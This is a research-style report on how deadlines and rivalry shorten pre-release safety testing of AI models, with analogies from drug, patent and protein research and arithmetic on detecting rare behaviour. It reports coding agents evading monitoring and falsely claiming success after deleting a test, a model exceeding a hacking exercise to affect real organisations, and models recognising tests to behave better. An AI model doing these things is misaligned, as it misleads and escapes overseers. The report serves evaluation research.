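With a deadline, the regulator earns a bonus for approving a drug before it passes, so the regulator lowers the bar and accepts weaker evidence. As soon as the deadline passes, the bonus disappears and the bar returns to its normal level. For example, say the bar is normally 10 and the bonus lowers it to 8. A drug whose true quality is 7 does not deserve approval, but a lucky run of results raises its estimated quality to 8.5. In month nine of a ten-month review, the regulator approves it. In month eleven, the regulator would wait for more evidence, which would probably bring the estimate back down.

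It follows that a larger bonus speeds up approvals and never makes mistaken approvals less likely. It also follows that approvals stop briefly right after the deadline, because the standard rises again and drugs that had almost met the lower standard are now well short of the new one. This fits Carpenter's finding that the approval rate for priority drugs peaked in month six and was lower afterwards.

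Moving the deadline back can produce more mistakes if the bonus stays the same, because the regulator applies the lowered standard for longer. The reward causes these mistakes, since evidence arrives at the same pace with or without a deadline and the regulator skips no step.

The model explains less about the last weeks before a deadline. In the model, the regulator's bar for approval is lower throughout the period before the deadline, so the model alone does not explain why approvals in month ten would turn out worse than those in month six. But a regulator with months to spare loses little by waiting, so one would expect the bar to drop mostly near the end.

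In Carpenter and Grimmer's simulations, raising a small bonus hardly increased mistakes, but mistakes rose steeply once the bonus reached a certain size. Mild pressure might therefore do almost no harm while slightly stronger pressure does a lot. They did not conclude that deadlines are harmful on balance, since approving good drugs sooner may do more good than the extra mistakes do harm.

### Less time for the same work

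The drug studies have to infer time pressure from dates, but the US Patent Office has on record how many hours an examiner is given for each application. Examiners get less time as they are promoted. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at grade 7 of the federal pay scale to 23.4 hours at grade 14.

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, Frakes and Wasserman followed about 9,000 examiners through such promotions, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions at different grades, so an examiner's natural leniency could not distort the result. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners did not simply receive easier ones.

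As the hours fell by about half, the share of applications granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on the method used to adjust for experience. Examiners also cited less earlier work that they had found themselves. They made fewer rejections for obviousness, which are slow because examiners must piece together several older inventions and explain why the new one adds nothing. Other kinds of rejection did not fall in the same way.

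Frakes and Wasserman tested whether experienced examiners granted more patents because they had become better at spotting good inventions. They looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. US patents granted by grade 14 examiners were seven percentage points less likely to be approved in both places than those granted by grade 7 examiners, so the additional patents were apparently weaker than average.

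Promotion also raises examiners' pay, but they get raises within a grade too, and their grant rates tended to fall between promotions before jumping at the next one. Supervision formally loosens only at the last two promotions, while grant rates rose at the earlier ones as well. Supervisors may informally check less after every promotion, and the data cannot rule this out, but it is hard to see why less supervision would mostly reduce the slowest kind of rejection. The examiner data are the best evidence here that less time leads to worse checking, because the cut in hours did not depend on how hard the application was.

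Hurried examiners mostly erred by granting patents they should have refused. Under US law an examiner must grant a patent unless there is a stated reason to refuse it, so an unfinished search ends in a grant. A review of the research on the legal scholarship site Jotwell notes that applicants were no more likely to appeal rejections by hurried examiners than rejections by others.

### Racing an unseen rival

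None of these reviewers was competing with anyone, but structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, often are. Most of the credit goes to the team that publishes first. Hill and Stein found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025) that teams that lose such a race receive 21% fewer citations.

In a second study, *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) asked whether racing lowers the quality of the work. They could measure quality because a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, scores every protein structure on objective measures, such as how fine a detail the data can show. They used facts known before a project began to predict how many citations each protein would bring. They then compared promising proteins, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with less promising ones at the 10th.

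The promising proteins were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished the structures of these proteins two and a half months sooner, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. A drop of that size would move a structure of average quality to about the 24th percentile.

Important proteins might be harder to solve. Adjusting for their size and complexity shrank the quality gap by only about a tenth, but these adjustments may miss other difficulties. Hill and Stein therefore turned to structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that map many kinds of protein and share the results. Only 19% of their structures led to a publication, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they had much less reason to race. In these groups, quality also fell as a protein's promise rose, but less steeply. Subtracting their decline from that of the other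 laboratories left 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein attribute to competition.

This subtraction assumes that hidden difficulty rises with promise equally in both groups. The structural-genomics groups worked on smaller and simpler proteins, so the assumption may not quite hold. On the other hand, if those groups felt some competition, the subtraction removes part of the effect being measured. Hill and Stein regard 0.4 as a cautious estimate.

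Protein structures that ended up in a race took about five months less than the rest but were of practically the same quality, which seems to count against the authors' claim that competition lowers quality. They reply that scientists respond to the threat of a rival, and that whether a race happens is a poor measure of that threat. Human proteins attract more rivals because of their medical uses. When the authors used this fact to estimate the threat, they again found faster and poorer work where the threat was greater. They also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how much competition researchers imagined. Those who imagined more said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks, though what people say they would do is weaker evidence than what they did.

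Scientists can also exaggerate the threat of competition. iSchools reported that when Hill and Stein surveyed 877 structural biologists, the respondents overestimated both their chance of losing a race and the damage that losing would do.

Later teams eventually repaired most of the lost quality, but usually by running a whole new experiment for about $120,000, which cost more than it would have for the first team to take longer. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion under their main assumptions.

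### From drug review to AI release

Patent examiners are probably the closest match for AI evaluators short of time. Examiners with too few hours made fewer of the rejections that take longest, and Charnock and colleagues similarly said that evaluators with a few weeks usually lack time to design new methods. The default when testing is incomplete matters just as much. If a developer launches on the planned date unless a test finds a danger, missing tests favour release, just as unfinished examination favours a grant at the Patent Office. Missing tests do less damage where the developer assumes the danger is present, as Anthropic does with known biological weapons.

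However, FDA reviewers decide on another organisation's product and gain nothing from its sales, whereas AI developers mostly judge their own models and gain customers, investment and prestige from an early launch. In Carpenter and Grimmer's terms, developers' bonus for being on time could be far larger than the FDA's. Developers can postpone a launch without asking anyone, and they stand to lose more directly than the FDA from a harmful release. But those losses are uncertain and come later, while a rival may launch within a week.

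A rival's launch also differs from an FDA deadline. The FDA's reviewers know their date from the start, and once they have missed it, they have little more to lose by taking longer. An AI developer often has to guess when a rival will launch, and may lose more customers every week it falls behind. Carpenter and Grimmer mention penalties that grow with each day of delay but leave them out of their model. With such penalties, releases may neither cluster before a fixed date nor drop off after it. Developers may hurry for months because of a rumour, as biologists hurry because of rivals they cannot see. A study that counted only tests just before a rival's actual launch would then miss much of the competitive pressure.

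Mistakes are easier to correct in AI models than in drugs. In Downing's study, a drug's first safety event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found a median of 2.2 years even for cancer drugs approved early on preliminary evidence, counting only those that had a safety event. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a safeguard or withdraw the model within days. Carpenter and Grimmer assume that an approval is hard to reverse. When a release is easier to reverse, it is more reasonable to release earlier and fix problems later, so some apparent haste may be sensible.

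Fixing a model after release works only if somebody notices the danger in time and the harm can be undone. A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its files, and a patch does not help the victims of an earlier attack.

A popular AI model can also gain millions of users within days, while doctors usually take up a new drug gradually. Suppose a fault causes serious harm once in every ten million uses, and people use the model 50 million times a day. If the developer takes a week to fix it, the fault will have caused about 35 cases of serious harm. A drug with the same risk per dose, given 1,000 times in its first week, would almost certainly have harmed nobody by then.

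## Measuring how hurried an evaluation was

Measuring time pressure means comparing the time an evaluation needs with the time it gets. The time it gets, called the testing window, runs from an evaluator's first access to a representative checkpoint until the release decision. Unlike the drug researchers, anyone studying AI models has to piece the dates together from system cards, evaluators' reports and press leaks.

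### Seven dates for each release

| Event | Who can date it |
|---|---|
| First representative checkpoint | The developer, after comparing it with the final model |
| Start of internal tests | The developer |
| Start of external access | Sometimes public |
| End of external access | Sometimes public |
| Last change to the model or its safeguards | The developer; outsiders can sometimes infer that it came after a certain test |
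| Release decision | The developer; outsiders know only that it came before the launch |
| Launch | Public |

The date of the release decision is private, so outsiders have to use the launch date, which makes every testing window look longer than it was. If staff use a model before the public does, the developer has made an earlier decision to release it internally, and the window for testing the risks of internal use ends with that decision.

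A checkpoint is representative if it performs about as well as the released model on the tests in question. The developer can check this by running the same tests on both. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports no significant differences between the versions it shared with outside testers and the one it released. With Claude Mythos Preview, however, some testers used an early version whose hacking ability was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version that partners received in April 2026 was much stronger, according to the research group Epoch AI. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* reports that AISI, the UK institute, also found a substantial gap between the two versions. So days spent testing the early version for hacking ability should not count towards the window.

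The date when safeguards last changed should be recorded separately from the date when the model last changed. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning one that works in general, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own tests confirmed this, but AISI could not properly test the final safeguards. AISI therefore had effectively no time with the released safeguards, however many days it had with the model.

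### Five measures and what they miss

An evaluation's length in days is the easiest measure to get, but even this can be ambiguous. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini says METR's work spanned 15 days, while METR says three weeks. Both are right if OpenAI counted working days. A researcher should convert all durations to working days and record whether the first and last days count.

Calendar days also don't measure how much work the evaluators did. METR tested several DeepSeek and Qwen models that were already public, so no launch date limited its time, yet it spent roughly one workday per model on elicitation. Evaluator-hours, the number of people multiplied by the hours each worked, would record this. Three people working eight hours a day for ten days make 240 evaluator-hours. Six people would reach the same total in five days, but they couldn't always do the same job, because some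 tests depend on the results of earlier ones. Evaluator-hours also leave out automated runs, the skill of the staff and any cap on how much they can use the model.

The share of planned tests finished comes closest to measuring the shortfall. This measure works only if evaluators write the plan before they know how much time they will get, because those who expect a short window plan less. METR (2026) chose a minimal set of tasks for Claude Mythos 5, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish the limit, and said it would need to develop more hard tasks. In a case like this, evaluators can finish every planned test without answering their main question. The measure also counts a quick automated exam the same as a month-long study with biologists, unless the researcher weights the tests by importance.

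The number of days between a launch and the nearest rival launch measures competition rather than lost testing time. It is easy to calculate from public dates, but it misses rival launches that a company feared if they came later than expected or never happened.

It also helps to record whether the developer announced the launch date before testing ended, since a public promise is harder to break than an internal plan. But many deadlines are never announced. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release o3 within a week, although it had not set a date. A researcher would have to record "no" for o3, even though its testers were apparently working towards that launch.

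### Testing windows from 2023 to 2026

The most useful public list is miclchen's, which quotes system cards and METR reports up to April 2026. Its author compiled it with an AI model and spot-checked the results. For later Claude releases, METR's own summaries report ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and, three weeks later, the same for Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). In the table, CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, SecureBio tests models for biological risks, and a dash marks a missing value.

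| Model and launch | Tester | Time before launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Whole programme | Six months, according to press reports |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | External groups | "A number of weeks", possibly in part after launch |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | External red-teamers | About ten weeks (inferred) |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), October 2024 | US and UK institutes | — |
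| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, with access from four weeks before launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI, Apollo Research | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
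| | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| | CAISI | One week |
| | Apollo Research | — |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| | AISI | — |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | METR | — |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| | AISI | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | AISI | — |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
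| Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November 2026 | METR | — |

Google is almost absent from the table, and miclchen's list has no duration for any Gemini model after 1.5 Pro. Even when an evaluator took part, the length of the evaluation is often missing. For example, US AISI and UK AISI wrote only that they had "a limited period" with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Companies and evaluators choose what to publish, so the table may not be typical of the industry.

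Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January, ten days before the launch on 5 February, but indicated that it had less time than those dates suggest. It declined to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. The share of its work that Apollo finished would be a better measure of how hurried this evaluation was than the number of days it had.

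### The Financial Times report

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (Jikguard, 2025) recounts that the report cited eight people, who were either OpenAI staff or outside testers. They also described less thorough work with fewer resources. Many outlets repeated the story, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025). All these articles rely on the same eight people, so they should count as one source.

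OpenAI had committed to testing its models for biological dangers by fine-tuning them, which means giving them extra training on specialised material, to see how dangerous they could become. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. A former technical employee said it was bad practice to test checkpoints that the company was still changing.

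OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no rule required fine-tuning tests and that the company followed best practice. In these statements, OpenAI argued that shorter testing was enough and did not deny that testing had become shorter.

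Comparing six months with a few days probably exaggerates the difference, though. GPT-4's six months appear to cover the whole testing programme, since OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before launch. The few days are the time particular testers had. METR had about three weeks to test o3 and o4-mini, which it still called "a relatively short time", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. A fair comparison would need the length of o3's whole programme, or the time each of GPT-4's testers had.

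### Have windows become shorter?

It is safer to follow one evaluator over time. Between September 2024 and February 2025, METR had six or seven days each with o1-preview, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It had at least two weeks with every later model for which a figure has been published, so its testing time roughly doubled in 2025. The six days with o1-preview also show that at least one outside tester had only days to test a model well before the Financial Times published its story.

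By contrast, AISI's testing time with Anthropic's models has fallen. It received Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Monday 22 September 2025, a week before launch, which left at most five working days. It then had eight calendar days, or six working days, with Opus 4.5, three with Opus 4.6 and none with Mythos 5.1. The decline may have been less steady than it looks, because AISI also tested Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, for which the table has no figures. Anthropic refused access to Mythos 5.1, which is different from allowing very little time, and eWeek points out that nobody has explained why Anthropic let AISI test Mythos 5 but not its successor.

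There has been no general decline since 2024. The reported fall from GPT-4 to the models of late 2024 is large enough that it is probably real, but nobody can determine its actual size without comparable figures.

### Do rivals' launches move the date?

The best direct evidence so far is the testimony in the Financial Times report. Launch dates are suggestive at most. Fable 5.1 and Astra came out two days apart, and Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about new models, noted that Meta had just released Muse Spark 1.3. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 came out in the same week.

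Launches would often fall this close together even if companies paid no attention to each other. Suppose a company's rivals together launch 24 important models a year, at random times. The period from two days before a given launch to two days after it covers five days, so the expected number of rival launches in that period is 24 × 5/365, or 0.33. The chance of at least one is 1 − e<sup>−0.33</sup>, or about 28%.

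Even a real cluster of launch dates would not show which developer, if either, changed its plans. OpenAI might have brought Astra forward, Anthropic might have hurried Fable 5.1 out because it expected Astra, or both might have kept to their schedules. Recording the planned launch date on the day external access begins would let researchers check whether the date moves after news of a rival model, and whether testers lose time as a result. Developers have these dates in their internal schedules, but the dates aren't public.

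METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, which came out two days before Astra, and the same with Opus 5.5, which came out 19 days after Astra. If a nearby rival launch had greatly reduced METR's time, the Mythos window should have been shorter than the Opus window. But this is a rough comparison of only two cases, and ten days may simply be the standard allowance, in which case any time pressure would have affected internal tests or other evaluators.

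After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models, according to Fortune (2026). The pause delayed training rather than extending a test, but it shows that a serious enough incident can make a company slow down despite competition.

### Smaller steps, automated tests and an earlier start

Testing windows could also shrink because companies release more often and change less each time. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The first and third releases were 153 days apart, so if each model had been tested for six months, the third would have been ready before testing of the first was over. Schedules can also speed up without a race between companies, because new models may be ready sooner. Fortune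 reported that OpenAI's AI agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work.

But frequent releases are not always small ones. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 only 69 days after Fable 5.1, and METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a computer can check. The total amount of testing in a year also matters. Five releases with ten business days of testing each get 50 days in total, while six months of testing comes to about 130. Frequent releases would make up for that difference only if smaller steps needed much less testing.

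Automation lets testers do more in a day. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own coding work. A person checking 100 tasks each working day would need over two years. But automation alone doesn't seem to explain the shorter testing windows. If it did, the slow tests that need specialists should have kept their time. The Financial Times reported that the tests missing for newer models were the fine-tuning tests for biological dangers, which need outside experts and custom data.

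Testing can also start before training ends. During the later stages of training Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave its staff several early versions to work with, collected hundreds of observations and ran an automated monitor on about a tenth of the model's actions in the company's coding tool. The length of AISI's testing window, less than a week, doesn't reflect any of this work. A company could halve the time it gives external testers while doing more testing overall, and outsiders could see this only if the company published the start date of its internal tests.

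### One release, measured

Claude Fable 5.1 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5.1, count as one release here, dated Tuesday 1 September 2026. If METR's ten business days ended before that date, they began on 18 August or earlier.

Calculating the shortfall also requires a figure for how much time the evaluation should have had. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, and the table uses that figure. The table also assumes that METR had three people working full time, an invented number.

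| Measure | METR | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Working days with the model | 10 | 0 |
| Shortfall from 20 working days | 10 | 20 |
| Evaluator-hours (invented staffing) | 240 | 0 |
| Share of planned tests finished | — | 0%, if AISI had planned any |
| Days from the nearest known rival launch | 2 | 2 |
| Launch date announced before testing ended | — | — |

METR's shortfall depends heavily on the assumed 20 days. METR ran only a few tests, to complement other evidence that included a questionnaire, an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff and the model's scores on 212 benchmarks. METR was under time pressure if it would have run more tests given another two weeks, but not if the few it ran were all it needed and took only ten days. METR called the assessment preliminary, which is consistent with both possibilities. AISI's result is easier to interpret, since any pre-release test would have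 needed more than zero days.

An average of the two would give five working days, which neither evaluator had. The window should therefore be recorded separately for each evaluator, along with the version tested. For the next release, Mythos 5.2, METR tested an early snapshot, and Anthropic could still change the model during the 32 working days that followed. The evaluation looks unhurried if judged only by dates, because METR's observations date from 23 September, 47 days before launch.

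## Judging what an evaluation loses when time is short

Losing ten working days ruins some tests and hardly affects others, so the number of days lost matters less than the work planned for them. An evaluator with enough computing power can rerun an automated exam overnight, but a trial in which volunteers spend two weeks in a laboratory takes two weeks regardless of budget.

### What more staff and computers can speed up

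| Work | How extra staff or computers help | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of an automated test | Thousands can run at once, up to the developer's usage cap | The longest single run |
| Trials with people | Several groups can work side by side | Recruitment, the sessions themselves, grading |
| Designing a new test | Several people can write tasks | Trying the tasks, finding them too easy or broken, rewriting them |
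| Debugging | Very little | One fault often hides the next |
| Reading transcripts | Readers can divide the pile, or an AI model can sort it | Agreeing on what a strange transcript means |
| Retesting after a fix | Old tests can run again quickly | Waiting for the fix, and starting over if it fails |

The last column shows why late changes do so much damage. OpenAI warned METR late about the bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and extra staff could not have started the reruns before that warning came. Similarly, a second team of experts would not have given AISI more time with GPT-5.5's safeguards after OpenAI repaired them.

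Extra people don't help much with reaching a conclusion either. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR published it on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment window closed on 16 March, though the companies' checks for confidential information presumably took some of that time. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, chose completeness over speed, and their account of the risks in summer 2025 came out on 28 October. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) mentions several revisions that followed from extra evidence. These assessments were bigger jobs than testing one model, but no launch depended on them, so they give some idea of how long careful work takes when nobody is rushing it.

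### How many tries a rare behaviour needs

Repeated runs are the easiest work to speed up, and simple arithmetic gives the number an evaluator needs. Let p be the frequency of some bad behaviour. The chance of not seeing it in one try is 1 − p. If the tries are independent, the chance of not seeing it in n tries is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

If a behaviour occurs on average once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who makes 10,000 tries has a 37% chance of missing it. Making 30,000 tries reduces that chance to 5%.

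The same formula shows what an evaluator can conclude from a clean result. Setting the chance of a miss at 5% and taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, p is about 3/n. After n clean tries, an evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the true frequency is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

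If a fault never appears in 30,000 tries, it probably occurs less than once in 10,000 uses, but it may still occur. If people use the model 50 million times a day, it could occur up to 5,000 times a day. To rule out a fault that does harm once in ten million uses, an evaluator would need 30 million tries without seeing it.

Running 30,000 tries takes five hours if each try takes one minute and 100 run at once. Tests of agents, where the model works alone with software tools, are much slower. At three hours per try, the same 30,000 would take more than five weeks with 100 running at once, but under four days with 1,000. A usage cap can therefore weaken testing as much as a short testing window.

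Some bad behaviour is common enough that even a short evaluation would probably catch it. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. About 2% contained severe attempts to evade monitoring, and about 2% contained severe misreporting of success. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that the conversion was complete. If a behaviour occurs in 2% of sessions, an evaluation of 150 sessions has about a 5% chance of missing it.

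Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved even more often in one of AISI's hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. At that rate, ten runs would have less than a 10% chance of missing the behaviour. Any evaluator has time for ten runs, but someone has to think of the right test first. In this one, AISI had given the model internet access and turned off its safeguards against hacking. On a closed network, the model could have run the same exercise 10,000 times without affecting anyone outside it.

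### Why 30,000 tries may be worth far fewer

The rule of three assumes that every try is independent, but evaluators often write a few hundred prompts and run each one many times. Suppose an evaluator runs 300 prompts 100 times each, and the model always misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others. The 30,000 runs then amount to only 300 independent tries, and the evaluator has a 97% chance of missing the problem.

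Usually the overlap is only partial. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of independent tries as

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ρ at 0.1, the 30,000 tries are worth about 2,750, and a clean result rules out only behaviour more frequent than about once in 900 tries. New prompts would help more than further runs of the old ones, but writing good prompts is slower work.

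Reviewers also have to notice the behaviour when it occurs. If they catch only half the cases, a behaviour that occurs in 2% of sessions is detected in only 1% of sessions. The chance of missing it entirely in 150 sessions rises from 5% to 22%.

Testing is much more likely to miss misbehaviour if the model recognises tests and behaves well in them. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 tries when it takes a situation to be real, but recognises nine tests out of ten, would misbehave about once in 100,000 test tries, and 30,000 tries would have a 74% chance of missing it. If the model recognised every test, running more tries or testing for another month would not reveal the misbehaviour.

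METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. Its main concern was that the model's ability to recognize tests had weakened the alignment assessment, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking test, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested. Until that disagreement is resolved, the rule of three gives no reliable upper limit for the newer models.

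### One week, three weeks and four

Charnock and colleagues warned that one to three weeks is usually too short for new methods, but they say basic prompts and public benchmarks can, in that time, give a rough idea of whether the model is near a capability threshold.

They note that some evaluators get less than a week, but do not separately describe what these evaluators can do. Presumably an evaluator with four days can do some of the same work on fewer topics, and may drop a test that breaks on the second day.

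With at least 20 business days, evaluators can design tests for a particular model, debug them, and repeat them enough times to get statistically reliable results. Charnock and colleagues suggest more than 20 days for experimental methods that examine the model's internal workings. They found no frontier developer that appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 days.

All this rests on a review of practice and expert discussion, not on an experiment, and the 20-day figure comes from the EU code. There is no reason to think that an evaluation gets much better between day 15 and day 20. Charnock and colleagues also assume that an evaluator has the same number of staff however long the window is. A longer window then always means more hours of work. Their comparison therefore cannot show whether evaluators need more days or just more people, a difference that matters a great deal to a developer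 deciding what to offer them.

Deeper access can make up for some lost time. A model chooses each word by assigning a probability to every possible next word, and a developer can let evaluators see these probabilities. In the simplest case, where the dangerous answer is a single word, an evaluator could read off a chance of one in 10,000 instead of trying 30,000 times. Documents about the model are less useful when time is short, because evaluators may not have time to read them. Charnock and colleagues conclude that one kind of access cannot generally replace another.

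### What evaluators said they lacked

Evaluators complain about time mostly when a launch is close. METR did so with o3 and o4-mini, Apollo Research with Opus 4.6, and AISI with Astra. After testing Mythos 5, METR wrote that a more confident assessment would need "more time, evaluations, and information from the model developer".

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which were not tied to a launch date, mostly raise other doubts. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developer intends (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and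 training.

They also thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker to them once they had seen examples that the company kept out of the public version. Another month of the same monitoring would not resolve these doubts about evidence and methods, though Anthropic could use a month to build better monitoring.

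The limits on METR's own work have more to do with time. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, with less access than the company has since announced for independent evaluators. More time and access would have let them check Anthropic's case more thoroughly, but would not have made the case stronger. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

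METR's other reviews of Anthropic's reports follow a similar pattern:

- METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers the report of February 2026 and concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. The models had become too good for the tests to be informative, and the case relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Harder tests take time to build, but a developer can build them long before a launch.
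- In its full review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) found several of the supporting arguments weak without more analysis and experiments. It would have been less confident still without the weeks of public use since the launch. Time did help here, but it was time after release, which no pre-deployment evaluation can supply.
- METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR saw this evidence, so the redactions mainly limit what readers can check.

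How far to trust any such statement depends partly on who makes it. An evaluator loses nothing by asking for more time, and a paragraph about limits helps protect it if the model later causes trouble. But evaluators also have a reason to hold back criticism, because they depend on developers for access, and Anthropic could edit the summary that METR drafted of its Mythos 5.1 evaluation. Still, complaints about time come mostly from evaluators with a launch ahead of them, which suggests that deadlines do limit the work, though the complaints don't show how much anyone missed.

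### What a second look found

Anthropic has published better evidence on that point. It searched for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems, and in July 2026 it disclosed three incidents, all from hacking tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company wanted to disclose quickly and had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident.

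The fourth incident occurred in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February. The transcript therefore existed before the launch, but Anthropic identified the incident about six months after the launch.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This third search was reassuring, but the much smaller second one had already found something important, so where Anthropic looked mattered more than how much it searched.

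Mythos 5 offers a rougher comparison, because METR had much more information for its later review as well as more time. In a quick evaluation in June, METR judged the model's abilities to be roughly in line with the existing trend. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic supplied a private version of its report and a great deal of internal data. METR still judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but now thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The added information may well have made the difference. METR also refers readers of its September observations on Mythos 5.2 to its later assessment, which draws on more internal evidence.

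Some faults last longer than any realistic testing period. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter that screens for dangerous content, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is. A day spent testing that filter might have exposed the gap, which a month of testing something else would have missed.

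None of these cases measures how much a score rises with further elicitation, but testers could find out with little extra work by recording the score after each day. If a model scores 40%, 52%, 57% and 58% on four successive days, the testers have probably found most of what their methods can bring out. If it scores 40%, 52%, 63% and 75%, they stopped too early, and the last score could be far below the model's real ability.

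### Does AI assistance make a week worth more?

In 2025, OpenAI defended its shorter tests by arguing that automation had made them more efficient. This is clearly true for some work. A person who spent five minutes on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed, working 1,800 hours a year, would need more than 400 years to finish.

But the slow work limits the total gain. If an evaluation takes 20 days and AI does half the work ten times as fast, the evaluation still takes 11 days, one for the accelerated half and ten for the rest. A five-day window then covers 45% of the work instead of 25%, which is a large improvement but still less than half. Even if AI did its half instantly, the rest would take ten days. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

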